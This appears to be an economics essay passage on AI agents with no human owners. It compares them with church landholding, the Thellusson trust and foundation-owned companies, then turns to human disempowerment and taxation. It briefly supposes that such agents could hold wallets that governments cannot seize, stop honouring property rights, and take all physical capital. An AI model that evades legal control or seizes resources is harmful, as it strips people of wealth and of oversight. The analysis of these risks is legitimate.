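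Edward I's Statute of Mortmain of 1279 prohibited gifts of land to the church and let the lord seize the land. It slowed the growth of the church's holdings but didn't reverse it, partly because later kings sold exemptions. Henry VIII's government reversed it between 1536 and 1540 by closing about 800 religious houses and taking their property.

The church's experience supports the claim that an undying owner can become very large, but the church grew mainly through gifts from people who feared for their souls, and only secondarily by reinvesting its rents. To grow the same way, ownerless agents would need many people to give or bequeath money to them, as Marc Andreessen did on a small scale with Truth Terminal. An agent's wealth may also be harder to seize than the church's, because a modern government with a forfeiture order may still lack the private key to the agent's wallet, whereas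 Henry VIII could find every monastery and take its land.

When the London merchant Peter Thellusson died in 1797, he left about £600,000 in trust to grow by compounding alone. The trustees had to reinvest the income until every son, grandson and great-grandson alive at his death had died, and only then divide the fortune among his descendants. The public feared that it would grow large enough to threaten the state. The courts upheld the will, but in 1800 Parliament limited most new arrangements of this kind to 21 years.

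By the time the trust ended in 1856, £600,000 growing at 5 percent a year would have become about £10.7 million. According to most accounts, the heirs received little more than the original sum, because lawsuits and poor management had used up the growth. In the model's terms, L was almost as large as the return. England removed the limit for most private trusts in 2010, apparently because lawmakers no longer feared that anyone could take over the country by accumulating wealth.

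Foundation-owned companies are the closest modern comparison to ownerless AI agents, since no person has a right to their final surplus. A charitable foundation holds about 94 percent of the shares in the German engineering company Bosch, and another controls the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk. Foundation-controlled companies make up a large part of the Danish stock market. These companies show that a business can grow for a century without any person being entitled to its surplus. American law is more restrictive, requiring private foundations to distribute about 5 percent of their investment assets each year and generally barring them from holding more than 20 percent of a company's voting stock.

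All these foundations have human boards and give money away, and a regulator can intervene if the board misbehaves. An ownerless agent would have none of these limits, but it would also lack the legal protection that let Bosch build factories openly for generations.

### Would people stay rich through the agents they own?

As ownerless agents capture a larger share of economic activity, they weaken a common reply to fears about automation, which is that people can live on the profits of AI systems even if nobody needs their work. That reply depends on the agents having owners who receive their earnings.

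People could still become richer in absolute terms. Suppose human wealth triples from $600 trillion to $1,800 trillion while ownerless wealth reaches $4,200 trillion. Humanity's share would have fallen to 30 percent. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people might lose influence through small steps, calls this relative disempowerment and warns that rising output could hide it while markets increasingly served AI operations instead of human preferences. People would be able to buy plenty of manufactured goods but might be outbid for land and electricity by ownerless agents with more than twice as much money.

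*The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a gentler version, "peaceful human disempowerment", in which people lose much of their relative wealth and authority but continue to cooperate with AI systems without violence. This requires the AI systems to keep respecting property rights that they may no longer need. Growiec and colleagues are uncertain whether they would. In the last of their scenarios, the two economies come into conflict over scarce resources, and AI takes all the physical capital.

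A government might try to protect people by taxing capital and sharing the proceeds. Arbel and colleagues think taxes could work especially well on AI-run corporations, because AI systems may not value leisure and so may not work less when taxed. They also expect people to keep the vote and use it to regulate AI. But the corporations they propose have identifiable human owners. Suppose capital earns $50 trillion a year and the government taxes those earnings at 20 percent. It would have $10 trillion to share if every owner paid, but $7 trillion if ownerless agents held 30 percent of the capital and paid nothing.

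Growiec and colleagues favor either such a tax or "universal basic capital", which would give everyone an equal, non-sellable stake in companies and machines. Neither policy would cover capital that people don't own. In the equations, it makes no difference to a country's residents whether the missing income goes to foreigners or to autonomous AI systems.

Governments might also become less responsive. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for taxing AI use by the token, compares a heavily automated economy to states that live on oil revenue and have little reason to please their citizens. It overstates the comparison by describing most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty, but the concern about incentives is reasonable. With ownerless agents, the effect would depend on whether governments could tax them. A government that couldn't would still depend on human taxpayers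 and have a strong reason to keep human-owned businesses alive, while one that learned to tax the agents might come to need them more than its voters.

If AI agents without human owners captured 1 percent of economic activity, most people would be little affected. The division of the other 99 percent would matter more to them, because ownership of capital is already very unequal. Growiec and colleagues cite a Gini coefficient of more than 0.9 for American public stock, on a scale where 1 means that one person owns everything. Someone who owned no shares and no agents would gain little from every AI system having a human owner.
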